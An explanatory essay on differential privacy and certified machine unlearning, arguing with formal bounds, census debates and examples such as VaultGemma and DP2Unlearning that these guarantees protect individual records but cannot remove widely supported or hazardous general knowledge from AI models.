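# Why differential privacy cannot remove population-level or hazardous knowledge from AI models

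## What differential privacy and certified unlearning promise

Differential privacy is a mathematical property of procedures that turn data into a result, such as a published statistic or a trained AI model. A procedure has this property if its result would be nearly the same with or without any one record in the data. Computer scientists devised it in 2006 to protect people whose details are in statistical databases, and it is now the standard formal definition of privacy in machine learning. Machine unlearning, a newer field, aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples, without retraining it. Its main formal definition is based on the mathematics of differential privacy.

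Differential privacy and certified unlearning both give guarantees about training examples. Since around 2024, AI safety researchers have also used "unlearning" to mean removing from a model the knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. How much these guarantees can help with that depends on their exact terms.

### Differential privacy

Start with a dataset D and a randomised procedure A that turns it into an output. In machine learning the output is a trained model, and the randomness comes from the starting weights, the order of the examples and any noise that the procedure adds. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. In the version that Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, recommend for machine learning, A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set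 R of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ

The inequality means that adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. D and D′ can swap places, so the inequality also limits how much the probability can fall. Smaller values of the privacy parameters ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. If both were zero, the output could not depend on the data, and the procedure would learn nothing.

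The original definition, in Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006), has no δ. Dwork gives the example of an insurer who consults a database before deciding whether to cover someone. The insurer may still refuse, but having that person's record in the database will not have made the refusal much more likely.

The parameter δ allows for rare failures. In the worst case that Ponomareva and colleagues describe, each record has some output that appears with probability δ if the record is in the data, and never otherwise. An attacker would then expect to identify about δn of n records, which is why the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n.

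To see what ε = 2 allows, ignore δ for a moment and note that e² is about 7.4. Suppose that training without a certain document leads to some outcome in 1 run out of 100. With the document, the outcome can occur in at most 7.4 runs out of 100. For an outcome that already happens half the time, multiplying by 7.4 gives a useless ceiling above 100%. The trick is to apply the inequality to the opposite outcome, which must keep at least 50% ÷ 7.4, or 6.8%. That leaves at most 93.2% for the original one. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) combines the two cases in one formula: a probability b can rise to at most the smaller of e^ε · b and 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − b). Some values:

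| Probability without the record | Ceiling at ε = 0.1 | Ceiling at ε = 2 | Ceiling at ε = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.1% | 7.4% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 73.9% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 54.8% | 93.2% | over 99.99% |

The last column matters because Ponomareva and colleagues report that deep learning researchers usually accept any ε up to 10, whereas values for simple database statistics tend to stay below 1. An ε of 10 gives a formal guarantee, but on its own it rules out very little about any single outcome.

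The guarantee also depends on the privacy unit, which is what counts as one record. It might be a single training example, or all the data that one person has contributed. For Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, the guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The training pipeline packs several short documents into one sequence and splits long documents across several. It can also sample the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. VaultGemma's guarantee is therefore not defined for a document, an author or a fact. A weaker bound, group privacy, covers several units at once, but it loosens quickly as their number grows.

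### How private training works

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) sets out the method usually used to train a model with differential privacy. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each batch of data, which is the direction in which to move the model's weights to reduce its errors, and takes a small step in that direction. The private version computes a separate gradient for every example and clips it, which means scaling any gradient longer than a threshold C down to length C. This limits how much any one example, however unusual, can affect the step. The private version then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and steps in the resulting direction. An accounting method adds up the privacy loss over all the steps to give the final ε and δ. VaultGemma took 100,000 such steps, with about 518,000 sequences in an average batch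 and noise with a standard deviation of roughly 0.61 times C. Nobody can weaken the guarantee by using the finished weights, however many questions they ask the model, provided they do not go back to the training data.

### Certified unlearning

The definition of unlearning grew out of people's requests that companies delete their data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to be forgotten, and other jurisdictions have passed or proposed similar rules. Erasing a person's record from a database is easy, but as Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) point out in *Descent-to-Delete*, this doesn't remove the record's influence on models already trained on it. The company could retrain every affected model without the record, but that would be enormously expensive if requests kept arriving.

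Cao and Yang, who coined the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, looked for methods that took less computation than retraining, but their deterministic definition of deletion suited only very structured problems. Training a neural network twice on the same data gives two different models, so there is no single retrained model to compare against. In 2019 Ginart and colleagues instead defined deletion as successful if the probability distribution of the models it produces is statistically indistinguishable from the distribution that retraining produces.

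Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, required the two distributions to be identical. Their method splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Deleting a point then requires retraining only the model whose shard held it. This was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, and 1.36 times as fast on the much harder ImageNet collection of photographs. Bourtoule and colleagues considered differential privacy as a shortcut but rejected it, because with any ε above zero each point can still have some influence.

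Neel and colleagues accepted a small gap and measured it in the way that Ginart and colleagues had borrowed from differential privacy. Their paper handles requests one at a time, additions as well as deletions, and compares the models that a company would publish. Later work restates the definition for a whole batch of deletions. Let F be the forget set, the listed training examples whose influence is to go. Let A(D∖F) be the retraining reference, the model that would result from training again on everything except F. An unlearning method U takes the original model, the data and the forget set, and returns a new model. It achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

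Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ R] + δ

*Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) calls a method that meets this condition certified unlearning, a fitting term because the condition requires a proof. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, use a variant in which the reference model also goes through the unlearning step, with an empty list of requests. Variants like this one share the same pair of inequalities, which *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) also builds on.

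Neel and colleagues give one such proof for models with a strongly convex loss, meaning that the training error forms a single bowl with one lowest point. Changing one of n records moves that point only slightly, by a distance that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. After a deletion, the old model is therefore already close to the new lowest point, and the algorithm takes a few ordinary training steps from there on the remaining data. The result is within a known distance of the model that retraining would have produced, and Gaussian noise scaled to that distance hides the difference. The loss of a large neural network does not form a single bowl, so this proof does not apply to such networks.

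The definition uses the same inequality and two parameters as differential privacy, and it also requires the inequality to hold for every set R. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) draws the parallel by treating the forget set as private data and the rest as public. Differential privacy compares two runs of one training procedure and covers every record in advance, before any deletion request. Certified unlearning instead compares a model produced by deletion with one produced by retraining, and it covers only the examples listed for deletion. Setting ε = 0 rules out all learning under differential privacy, but in unlearning a full retraining achieves it.

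A model trained with (ε, δ)-differential privacy already satisfies the unlearning definition for any one record, so the company can answer a request to remove that record without changing the model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and adds that requests to remove several records need the weaker group bound.

Certified unlearning does not promise privacy in general. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, any deletion method judged against perfect retraining lets an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct nearly all of the other participants' training data. The definition still fits its original purpose well, because a person withdrawing their own records can list them and wants the model to be as it would have been without them.

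### A correct answer as a set of models

Both definitions apply to every set R of models, including sets defined by what a model knows. For a question with a known right answer, let R contain every possible setting of the weights with which the model answers correctly. The trained model then lies in R exactly when it answers correctly, so both definitions limit the probability of a correct answer. If the model picks its words partly at random, the limit still holds, because that randomness can be counted as part of the procedure. The same reasoning applies to an exam, with R containing, for example, every model that scores at least 70%.

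These probabilities are over repeated training runs, not over questions. A 40% probability of answering a question correctly means that about 40 of 100 training runs, each with fresh random choices, should produce a model that answers it correctly.

Researchers define memorisation of a training example using Feldman's score, which is the probability that a model gives the example's label when the example is in the training data, minus the probability when it is not. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model trained on the photograph may well answer "chair", while a model trained without it is unlikely to, so the score is high. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proves that under ε-differential privacy the score cannot exceed 1 − e^(−ε), which is 86 percentage points at ε = 2. The formula in *Memorization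 Is Not Extraction* lowers that limit to 76 percentage points, which corresponds to an answer's probability rising from 12% to 88%.

Memorisation in real training seems to stay well under these ceilings. The same 2024 paper reports an experiment on the 500 most heavily memorised images in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. It involved training 240 private models at six values of ε between 1 and 50, including a random half of the 500 images in each run, and comparing the runs that included an image with those that left it out. Memorisation rose with ε but stayed significantly below the theoretical limit at every value tested.

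The set R can also contain the models that correctly answer a question from outside the training data, even one that nobody has written down before. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) defines the "cross-influence" of one record on the model's predictions about another.

For unlearning, the same step limits how far the unlearned model's answer probabilities can differ from those of the retraining reference. Suppose that ε is 0.1, δ is negligible, and the reference would answer some question correctly with probability 2%. The unlearned model must then answer it correctly with a probability between 1.8% and 2.2%. If the reference's probability were 90%, the unlearned model's would have to be between 88.9% and 91.0%. A model that had become much worse at the question than the reference would fail the certificate, just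 as a much better one would.

### A detail, a fact and a skill

How much these limits restrict what a model knows depends on how the training data supports that knowledge. The mathematics was designed for knowledge that comes from a single record, such as a ten-digit phone number that appears in only one training email. A model trained without that email could only guess the number, with about one chance in ten billion of being right. If the email is included and fits into one privacy unit, a model trained with VaultGemma's privacy parameters still has a chance below nine in ten billion.

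The boiling point of ethanol is on thousands of pages. A model trained without one of them would learn it just as well from the rest, so the probability of a correct answer is high whether or not that page is included. The inequality holds but has no effect here, because removing the page doesn't change that probability.

No page contains the ability to find a program's fault from its error messages. A model learns it from manuals, forum threads, textbooks and a great deal of code, most of it not about error messages, so it is unclear which examples a developer would have to leave out to get a model without it. Triantafillou and colleagues raise this difficulty for general capabilities such as edge detection in images, which may arise from many different examples with no natural subset to remove. They exclude such capabilities from their definitions.

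Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that would materially help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. One leaked file might contain a dangerous detail, ordinary textbooks contain many of the relevant facts, and the practical skill to use them may come from a whole scientific literature. Only the leaked detail resembles the phone number, in that unlearning a single document might be enough to deal with it.

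Early unlearning research had little reason to distinguish removing examples from removing knowledge, since its typical case was a user with a list of their own records. Triantafillou and colleagues describe how the term then spread to toxic language, copyrighted books, artistic styles and, with the work of Li and colleagues in 2024, knowledge that could help a malicious person develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Researchers now dispute whether one word should cover all of this. Safety researchers adopted a definition in which the thing to remove is a set of examples, but they want to remove something a model can know or do, whichever examples taught it. This raises the question of whether a guarantee about examples can also apply to knowledge.

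## Why differential privacy permits learning about a population

The people who designed differential privacy wanted analysts to learn general facts from data. They first considered requiring that a database reveal nothing new about anybody, but proved that no one can publish useful statistics and meet that requirement. The definition they adopted instead limits what one person's record adds to the result, without limiting what the records show together.

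### Dalenius's goal

The stronger promise goes back to the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius, who in 1977 proposed a definition of disclosure for agencies that publish statistics. In his sense, a disclosure happens whenever the published figures let someone estimate a fact about a person more accurately than they could without those figures (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017, *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*). The person need not be in the data, and the estimate can draw on outside information. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, restate the definition as the goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not have learned without it.

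An agency could meet this goal by collecting no data, as *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) points out. Dalenius himself did not think agencies should aim for zero disclosure. He called it "not operationally feasible", because it would unreasonably restrict the statistics they could release.

Dwork and Naor explain the difficulty with a parable. Suppose that a person's exact height is sensitive, and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who knows only that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman knows very little about her height. But if the database puts the Lithuanian average at 5 feet 6 inches, they can work out that Gross is 5 feet 4. This ordinary statistic reveals her height whether or not she is in the database. Making the average slightly less precise doesn't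 help much, since an average that is right to within half an inch still reveals her height to within half an inch.

### The impossibility proof

Dwork and Naor prove that something similar can happen with any useful database. They compare an analyst who can query the database with an outsider who cannot, and give both the same hint. They show that there is a hint that almost always lets the analyst uncover a secret in the data but almost never lets the outsider do so.

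The proof constructs the hint deliberately. Let w be the useful answers that the database provides, written as a string of 0s and 1s, and let y be a secret ℓ bits long. Someone who knows both of them takes three steps:

1. They pick a random seed s and put w and s through a randomness extractor. This is a function that turns a long, partly predictable string into a shorter one, r, that looks like ℓ fair coin flips.
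2. They combine y and r bit by bit, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. The result is y ⊕ r.
3. They hand out the hint (s, y ⊕ r).

If the secret is 1011 and r is 0110, the second part of the hint is 1101. The outsider can't work out the secret from 1101, because every four-bit secret would produce it under some value of r. The analyst gets w from the database, computes r from w and s, and combines r with 1101 to recover 1011. Cryptographers call r a one-time pad.

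If the database adds noise, the analyst's copy of w will contain errors, and an ordinary extractor would give the wrong pad. Dwork and Naor therefore use a fuzzy extractor, which produces an extra public string that lets anyone with roughly the right answers compute the exact pad. The attack still works under noise, including the noise of differential privacy, as long as most of the answers remain correct.

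The theorem needs three assumptions. The useful answers must be hard to guess in advance: in the version without noise, even the best guess at the whole of w must succeed with probability no higher than about 2^(−3ℓ). The data must contain a secret of length ℓ, except with some small probability γ. And without a hint, nobody may be able to find a secret with more than a small probability μ, even by using the database. The analyst's chance of success then exceeds the outsider's by at least

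1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^(−ℓ))

where η measures how far the pad is from truly random. If γ, μ and η are each 1% and the secret is 20 bits long, the gap is about 97 percentage points.

Dwork and Naor call their attacker "arguably contrived" and say that the result is no reason to stop working on disclosure. They conclude that a useful mechanism cannot rule out every disclosure when attackers may have outside information, and that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids this problem because the recipient of a message has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, but with a public database the legitimate user and the attacker can be the same person.

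### Smoking and cancer

Gross could lose her secret without being in the database, so no rule about how to handle her record could have protected it. Dwork and her colleague Frank McSherry responded by replacing Dalenius's goal with differential privacy, which compares what happens when a person takes part with what happens when they stay out. Something harmful may still happen, as in Dwork's example of the insurer, but withholding the person's record would have done little to prevent it. Dwork and Naor write that they specifically aim to disclose aggregate information about large groups, and expect the privacy bounds to "disintegrate with increasing group size".

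The usual example is smoking. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) presents it using Hammond and Horn's study of 187,866 American men, which in 1954 gave the first published statistics linking cigarettes to deaths from lung cancer. Because of research like this, an insurer knows that a man born in 1990 who smokes is at higher risk, and charges him more. The study disclosed something about him by Dalenius's definition, although he was born decades after it ended.

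A hypothetical example shows how the two standards differ. Suppose an insurer put a smoker's chance of dying of lung cancer at 1% before the study and 10% after it. Dalenius's goal limits that change. If the limit were a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1, the insurer's estimate could rise only to about 1.1%, and the agency would have to suppress the finding that smoking causes cancer. Differential privacy instead limits the difference between the estimate after the full study and the estimate after the same study without one man's record. If 100,000 of the men smoked, leaving one of them out would change the measured death rate by about a thousandth of a percentage point at most. The added noise hides a difference that small, and the insurer arrives at about 10% with or without his record.

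In *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008), Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that under differential privacy, an attacker reaches nearly the same conclusions with or without any one person's record, whatever the attacker already knows. They use a smoking study to explain why nobody can promise that the attacker would reach the same conclusions if none of the data were used.

Abowd and Hawes accept that the higher premium harms the smoker, but they argue that the study did not breach his confidentiality because it cannot have relied on any information he provided. The designers' case for differential privacy therefore doesn't depend on general knowledge being harmless.

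### The census dispute

People began to argue publicly about this distinction when the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. The Bureau did so because its own staff had carried out an attack on the 2010 census, reconstructing a record for each person from the totals in the published tables. Of these records, 91.8% exactly matched the confidential ones on location, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

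One part of the attack shows the difference between a leak and an inference. Abowd and Hawes report results for people who were not of the most common race on their block and were the only ones of their age and sex there. The attack used commercial databases to put names to 13.7% of them, and 89.2% of those matches were correct, including race and ethnicity. Guessing the most common race on the block would have been wrong for all of these people, so the right answers must have come from their own census forms.

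In April 2021 the Bureau published a test version of the 2010 data with the new protection applied. *The use of differential privacy for census data* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used it to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. The method combined each voter's name with the racial make-up of their census block. The table gives the share of voters the method misclassified.

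| Names used, with the address | Original 2010 data | Protected, ε = 12.2 | Protected, ε = 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last | 15.1% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Last and first | 12.1% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Last, first and middle | 10.0% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

In an early version of the paper, Kenny and colleagues concluded that the protected data "may not provide universal privacy protection". Ten researchers, including Dwork and Naor, responded in June 2021 with a statement, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. They imagine a 40-year-old smoker, Mr. S, whose raised cancer risk is known from research done before he was born. In the North Carolina test, a voter's name and address correspond to Mr. S's smoking, and the voter's predicted race corresponds to his cancer risk. A voter who moves across the country or changes their name may get a different prediction, because the prediction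 depends on how names, places and ethnicity are correlated in the population. The ten wrote that treating this as a breach would be "to define science to be a privacy attack". They took the unchanged accuracy as good news because it meant the noise had left the statistical pattern intact.

Kenny and colleagues are more guarded in the published paper. They grant that an accurate prediction doesn't necessarily violate differential privacy, but they think it should count when people weigh the new system's benefits against its drawbacks. They also question whether the definition suits a census, because census takers try to count everyone, whether or not they volunteer. This doubt is reasonable, since a comparison between taking part and staying out means most to someone who has the choice.

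The results fit the ten researchers' interpretation. An ε of 12.2 lets probabilities change by a factor of about 200,000, so the results in that column alone would be weak evidence about strong privacy protection. At ε = 4.5 the factor is 90, and the error rates still rose by only half a percentage point or less. Local figures lost much more accuracy. Kenny and colleagues simulated thousands of ways to divide a school district in East Ramapo, New York, into wards. On the original data, 6,774 of these plans had two wards in which most registered voters were Black or Hispanic. On the protected data, 56% of those plans appeared to have only one. The noise and the Bureau's later adjustments had distorted figures for individual blocks but not the statewide pattern. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) finds that people drawing state legislative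 districts can still produce balanced plans if they allow for the noise.

### Correlated records

Kifer and Machanavajjhala raised a more basic objection in 2011 with their no-free-lunch theorem. It applies to any mechanism whose output reliably distinguishes between some possible databases, as a useful mechanism's output must. For each such mechanism, they construct a population in which an attacker has no idea about some sensitive fact beforehand and is almost certain of it after seeing the output. Dwork and Naor's earlier argument relied instead on giving the attacker a hint chosen to defeat the mechanism.

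Suppose an illness is so contagious that either everyone in a village of 1,000 people has it or nobody does, with equal odds. A health agency publishes the number of cases with differentially private noise at ε = 0.1, which changes the count by about ten on average. The published count will be close to 0 or close to 1,000, so it reveals whether each villager has the illness. Refusing to take part wouldn't keep a villager's status private, because the other 999 records give the same answer.

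Some researchers concluded that differential privacy implicitly assumes that records are independent. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) gives contagious disease as a case where that assumption would be unreasonable. Another common approach is to imagine an attacker who already knows everyone's record except the target's. In the village, such an attacker would know the target's health before the agency published anything. Kifer and Machanavajjhala later developed Pufferfish privacy, in which the data's owner states which secrets to protect and what attackers might believe.

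Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, describe an attack on real data from Gowalla, a social network whose users shared their locations. They inferred where people had been by combining differentially private answers with knowledge of who their friends were. Mittal also points out that removing your genome from a database may not keep it secret if a close relative's genome is still there.

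McSherry replied in the comments below their post that the guarantee of differential privacy needs no assumption about independence. It promises that nothing bad will happen to people as a result of taking part, however closely their records are related. He separated your secrets, which you can keep by withholding your data, from secrets about you, which others can work out without your help. Differential privacy covers only your secrets, and McSherry doubted that secrets about you were a matter of privacy. If they were, he argued, learning that smoking is bad for most people would violate every smoker's privacy. He applied the same reasoning to Mittal's example: "In a very real sense, your genomic information is not *your* secret." Tschantz and colleagues report that elsewhere he called the wish to block such inferences "forgettability", after the European right to be forgotten, and objected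 that blocking them would stop people from using data and making scientific progress.

Mittal liked the distinction but thought it supported his position. He argued that withholding your own record is often not enough to protect you in social, communication and genetic data, and that engineers who apply differential privacy without noticing this may give users less protection than they expect. That seems right as a warning about expectations, but his group's measurements are harder to interpret. Liu told McSherry that in their experiments an attacker who knows the correlations gains some information even at ε = 0. At that setting the published answer cannot depend on the data, so the apparent leak must come from what the attacker already knew.

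Tschantz and colleagues trace the disagreement to the difference between causation and correlation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. Changing only Ada's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing Ada's genes would change her record and possibly Byron's, so the limit becomes e^(2ε). Differential privacy limits the effect of a record, however the records are related, but not how much the result reveals about a trait that several records reflect.

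Tschantz and colleagues also discuss a neural network that Wang and Kosinski trained to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. With differentially private training, each participant could have been sure that their own photographs made little difference to the network. But anyone could still have used the network on a photograph of a participant or a stranger. Refusing to take part would have done almost nothing to prevent this, and Tschantz and colleagues observe that a worried person would have to persuade other people to stay out too.

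### A subject in place of a person

Like "smoking causes cancer", a hazardous laboratory procedure that appears in hundreds of papers is a general fact that doesn't depend on any one record. A differentially private method that learns it is working as its designers intended.

*Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints* gives a small example of how such facts can be learned despite the noise. A company publishes the number of employees at each salary level, adding separate noise to each count. It has already published the exact differences between the true counts. An attacker can therefore use each noisy count to estimate how many people earn the same as Alice, an employee, then average the estimates so that their errors tend to cancel. With ε = 1 and 100 salary levels, the typical error falls from about 1.4 people to 0.14, so rounding to the nearest whole number nearly always gives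 the true count. This works even if the company never publishes the count for Alice's level. Similarly, in private training, documents that teach the same procedure push the model's weights in similar directions, so their effects add up, while the noise has no preferred direction.

A developer who wants the procedure gone from a model might promise that access to the model will not let anyone learn anything about the topic that they could not learn without it. This is close to Dalenius's goal, with a topic in place of a person, and Dwork and Naor may have already proved it impossible.

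Their proof still applies formally, because it doesn't require the secret to be about a person. Let y be a missing detail of the procedure, and let w be the model's answers to difficult questions about Lithuanian grammar. Someone who knows both can derive a key r from w and publish y ⊕ r as a hint. Anyone with the model can then use its answers to recover the detail. This would work even if the developer had left everything about the procedure's subject out of the training data. No useful model, even one that knows nothing about weapons, can meet the absolute promise against every conceivable hint.

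That mainly shows that the absolute promise is the wrong requirement. Whoever writes the hint must already know the dangerous detail and could simply pass it on, so a safety guarantee can reasonably ignore such hints. The theorem's assumptions also fit a language model less well than a census. Census answers come from confidential forms, which the outsider cannot see. Much of what a language model knows is public, so an outsider could look up the grammar, compute the pad and read the secret without the model, which would remove the gap between analyst and outsider. The theorem also treats the secret as something that varies from one possible database to another, whereas a working procedure is the same in all of them. Applying the theorem would therefore require treating the attacker's ignorance of the procedure as chance.

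The height parable illustrates the real difficulty better, because its hint is something a person could plausibly know. Suppose someone learns that a dangerous procedure is a standard laboratory method with one step changed. That doesn't help them much if they can't carry out the standard method, but a model that teaches the method well may supply the rest. In that case usefulness really is the obstacle, because the knowledge the attacker lacks is harmless in itself. Other knowledge matters almost only to someone building a weapon, and a developer can leave it out without making the model much less useful. A health agency can't leave out the finding that smoking is harmful, because the public needs the warning even though the same finding raises smokers' premiums.

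The theorem therefore allows narrower promises that state what an attacker already knows, and Dwork and Naor insist that any discussion of limiting disclosure must deal with outside information. Their solution, comparing outcomes with and without one participant, is harder to apply to a subject. It works for people because each person has a record to give or withhold, and a subject has no record of its own. Leaving out one paper on the procedure makes as little difference as leaving out one page on the boiling point of ethanol. The developer cares about the difference between training with and without the full subject set, which is every training example that teaches the subject, whether or not anyone has identified it. For differential privacy to limit that difference directly, its privacy unit would have to be as large as that set.

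## Can the protected unit be widened from one example to a whole subject?

Differential privacy is one of the strongest guarantees about trained models, so a developer might want it to cover a whole subject. They could work out what a guarantee for one record implies for many records together, or treat everything on a subject as a single record.

### The case for trying

Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, stresses that the guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever an attacker already knows and whatever methods they use. It also holds however the weights are later used, including for further training on other material.

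These features are valuable when only one record contains a dangerous detail. Suppose a leaked file fits into a single sequence, and an attacker using any prompts, tools and extra training could get the detail 1% of the time from a model trained without the file. If the developer trained the real model privately with ε = 2, the same attack would succeed at most 7.4% of the time. This protection works even if nobody knows the file is there, whereas deletion and filtering work only on documents that somebody has identified.

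Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, built this protection into an unlearning system for language models. It has three stages:

1. Train a base model with differential privacy and keep a copy. One version of the system clips the gradients and adds noise to them. Another replaces informative phrases in the training text with randomly chosen words of similar meaning, then trains normally.
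2. Train the base model further on the original text to recover the lost accuracy, and release the result.
3. When someone asks for records to be forgotten, discard the released model, go back to the base model, and train it further on all the original text except those records.

The forgotten records can then affect the final model only through the private base model, so the base model's guarantee also applies to the final model.

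Al Mahmud and colleagues tested the system on TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They used it to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the collection from two fairly small language models, Microsoft's Phi-1.5B and Meta's Llama 2 7B. A statistical test then compared each unlearned model with one trained only on the retained records, and a p-value below 0.05 counted as failure. At ε = 1, Phi's p-values were between 0.90 and 0.99, while Llama 2's fell from 0.9999 to 0.18 as the share removed grew. Four common unlearning methods that offer no guarantee all failed at 5% and 10%. Unlearning took about 45 minutes for Llama 2, compared with 96 for retraining. After unlearning, one model described an invented author's father, a florist in the original data, as a well-respected athlete.

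These are good results, but the formal guarantee explains little of them. In the version with noisy gradients, the scores were nearly identical at every ε from 0.5 to 100, and an ε of 100 guarantees practically nothing. A likelier explanation is that the base model had learned very little about the authors. Phi's score for reproducing the right answers was 0.45 before training on the collection, 0.42 after private training and 1.00 after ordinary training.

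The guarantee of unlearning also covers only the 4,000 invented records, not anything Phi and Llama 2 had learned before, because Microsoft and Meta had trained them without differential privacy. Those records are an easy case because no other text mentions the invented authors. If a forgotten fact could also be learned from the retained text, the model would relearn it in the third stage.

Al Mahmud and colleagues would not count this as a failure, because they want a model to lose specific details but keep the general meaning. They consider that enough for data protection and copyright law, but the general meaning of a hazardous procedure may be the dangerous part.

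The tests also differ from the proof because they removed 40, 200 or 400 records at a time, while the proof relies on a guarantee for one record.

### From one record to many

Group privacy is the guarantee that remains for several records at once, and it follows from applying the definition repeatedly. Start with a dataset D₀ and remove k records one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, D_k. Let p₀ be the probability that training on D₀ produces a model in some set R, let p₁ be the same probability for D₁, and so on. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so

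p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ

p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₂ + δ

Putting the second line into the first gives

p₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₂ + δ(1 + e^ε)

and after k steps

p₀ ≤ e^(kε) · p_k + δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

If δ is zero, this turns ε into kε, a rule that *Make Up Your Mind* (2016) credits to the 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith. Otherwise δ grows too. The sum in brackets equals (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), as in *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021). This growth is easy to underestimate. Several results in Vadhan's tutorial left out a factor of k from a simpler version of the bound, k · e^(kε) · δ, and his *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) corrects them.

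DP2Unlearning's smallest forget set has 40 records. At ε = 1, the factor e^(kε) is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the formal guarantee for the whole set is worthless, even though the measured forgetting was good.

The definition of neighbours determines what counts as one step. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) defines neighbours as datasets that differ by one added or removed record, and notes that replacing a record then takes two steps, a removal and an addition. A guarantee of ε = 2 for adding or removing a record therefore becomes ε = 4 for replacing one.

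Repeated copies count separately as well. *The Cost of Privacy* (2019) proves a version of the group bound for a procedure that draws records at random with replacement, where a record drawn r times counts as r records. In training data such as VaultGemma's, a document that fits into one sequence can appear seven times, and the factor at ε = 2 is then e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

### The ceiling on a fact

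Suppose a model trained on none of the sequences that support a fact would answer a question about it correctly 1% of the time. At ε = 2 and with negligible δ, one supporting sequence can raise this to at most 7.4%, and two can raise it to at most 55%. For three, this bound is e⁶ × 1%, or 403%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

A weak limit remains if the calculation also uses the opposite outcome, which in the example is a wrong answer. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that two privacy parameters cannot describe exactly how protection weakens for groups. It uses a whole curve instead, and obtains the limit for k records by applying the one-record limit k times. In general, no tighter limit is possible. In the example, the ceiling of 55% for two sequences leaves at least a 45% chance of a wrong answer. A third sequence can divide that chance by at most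 7.4, to 6.1%, so the ceiling for three sequences is 93.9%.

The table applies this method with VaultGemma's privacy parameters. The last column is for the ten-digit phone number from the earlier example, which starts from a chance of one in ten billion.

| Supporting sequences | e^(kε) × 1% | Ceiling for the 1% fact | Ceiling for the phone number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
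| 2 | 55% | 55% | 1 in 160 million |
| 3 | 403% | 93.9% | 1 in 21 million |
| 5 | over 100% | 99.9% | 1 in 390,000 |
| 10 | over 100% | over 99.99% | 5.7% |
| 12 | over 100% | over 99.99% | 92% |

The guarantee can therefore still protect a random secret that is repeated a few times, because the model starts with almost no chance of guessing it, but there is no such margin for a fact the model might guess anyway. Because of δ, the limit disappears once about 14 sequences contain the 1% fact or about 24 contain the phone number.

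Widely known facts have far more support than that. VaultGemma's training data contains 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. A fact that appears in only one sequence in ten million would have about 1,270 supporting sequences, which together contain about 1.3 million tokens, perhaps the length of ten novels. With ε = 2, kε for this group is 2,540.

A high ceiling means only that the guarantee can't rule out that the model has learned the fact. A procedure that ignores its training data and picks every weight at random satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0, and so also at ε = 2. The ceiling calculated from ε = 2 for 1,270 sequences would be 100%, even though the model would have learned nothing. Finding out whether a model has learned the fact requires a test.

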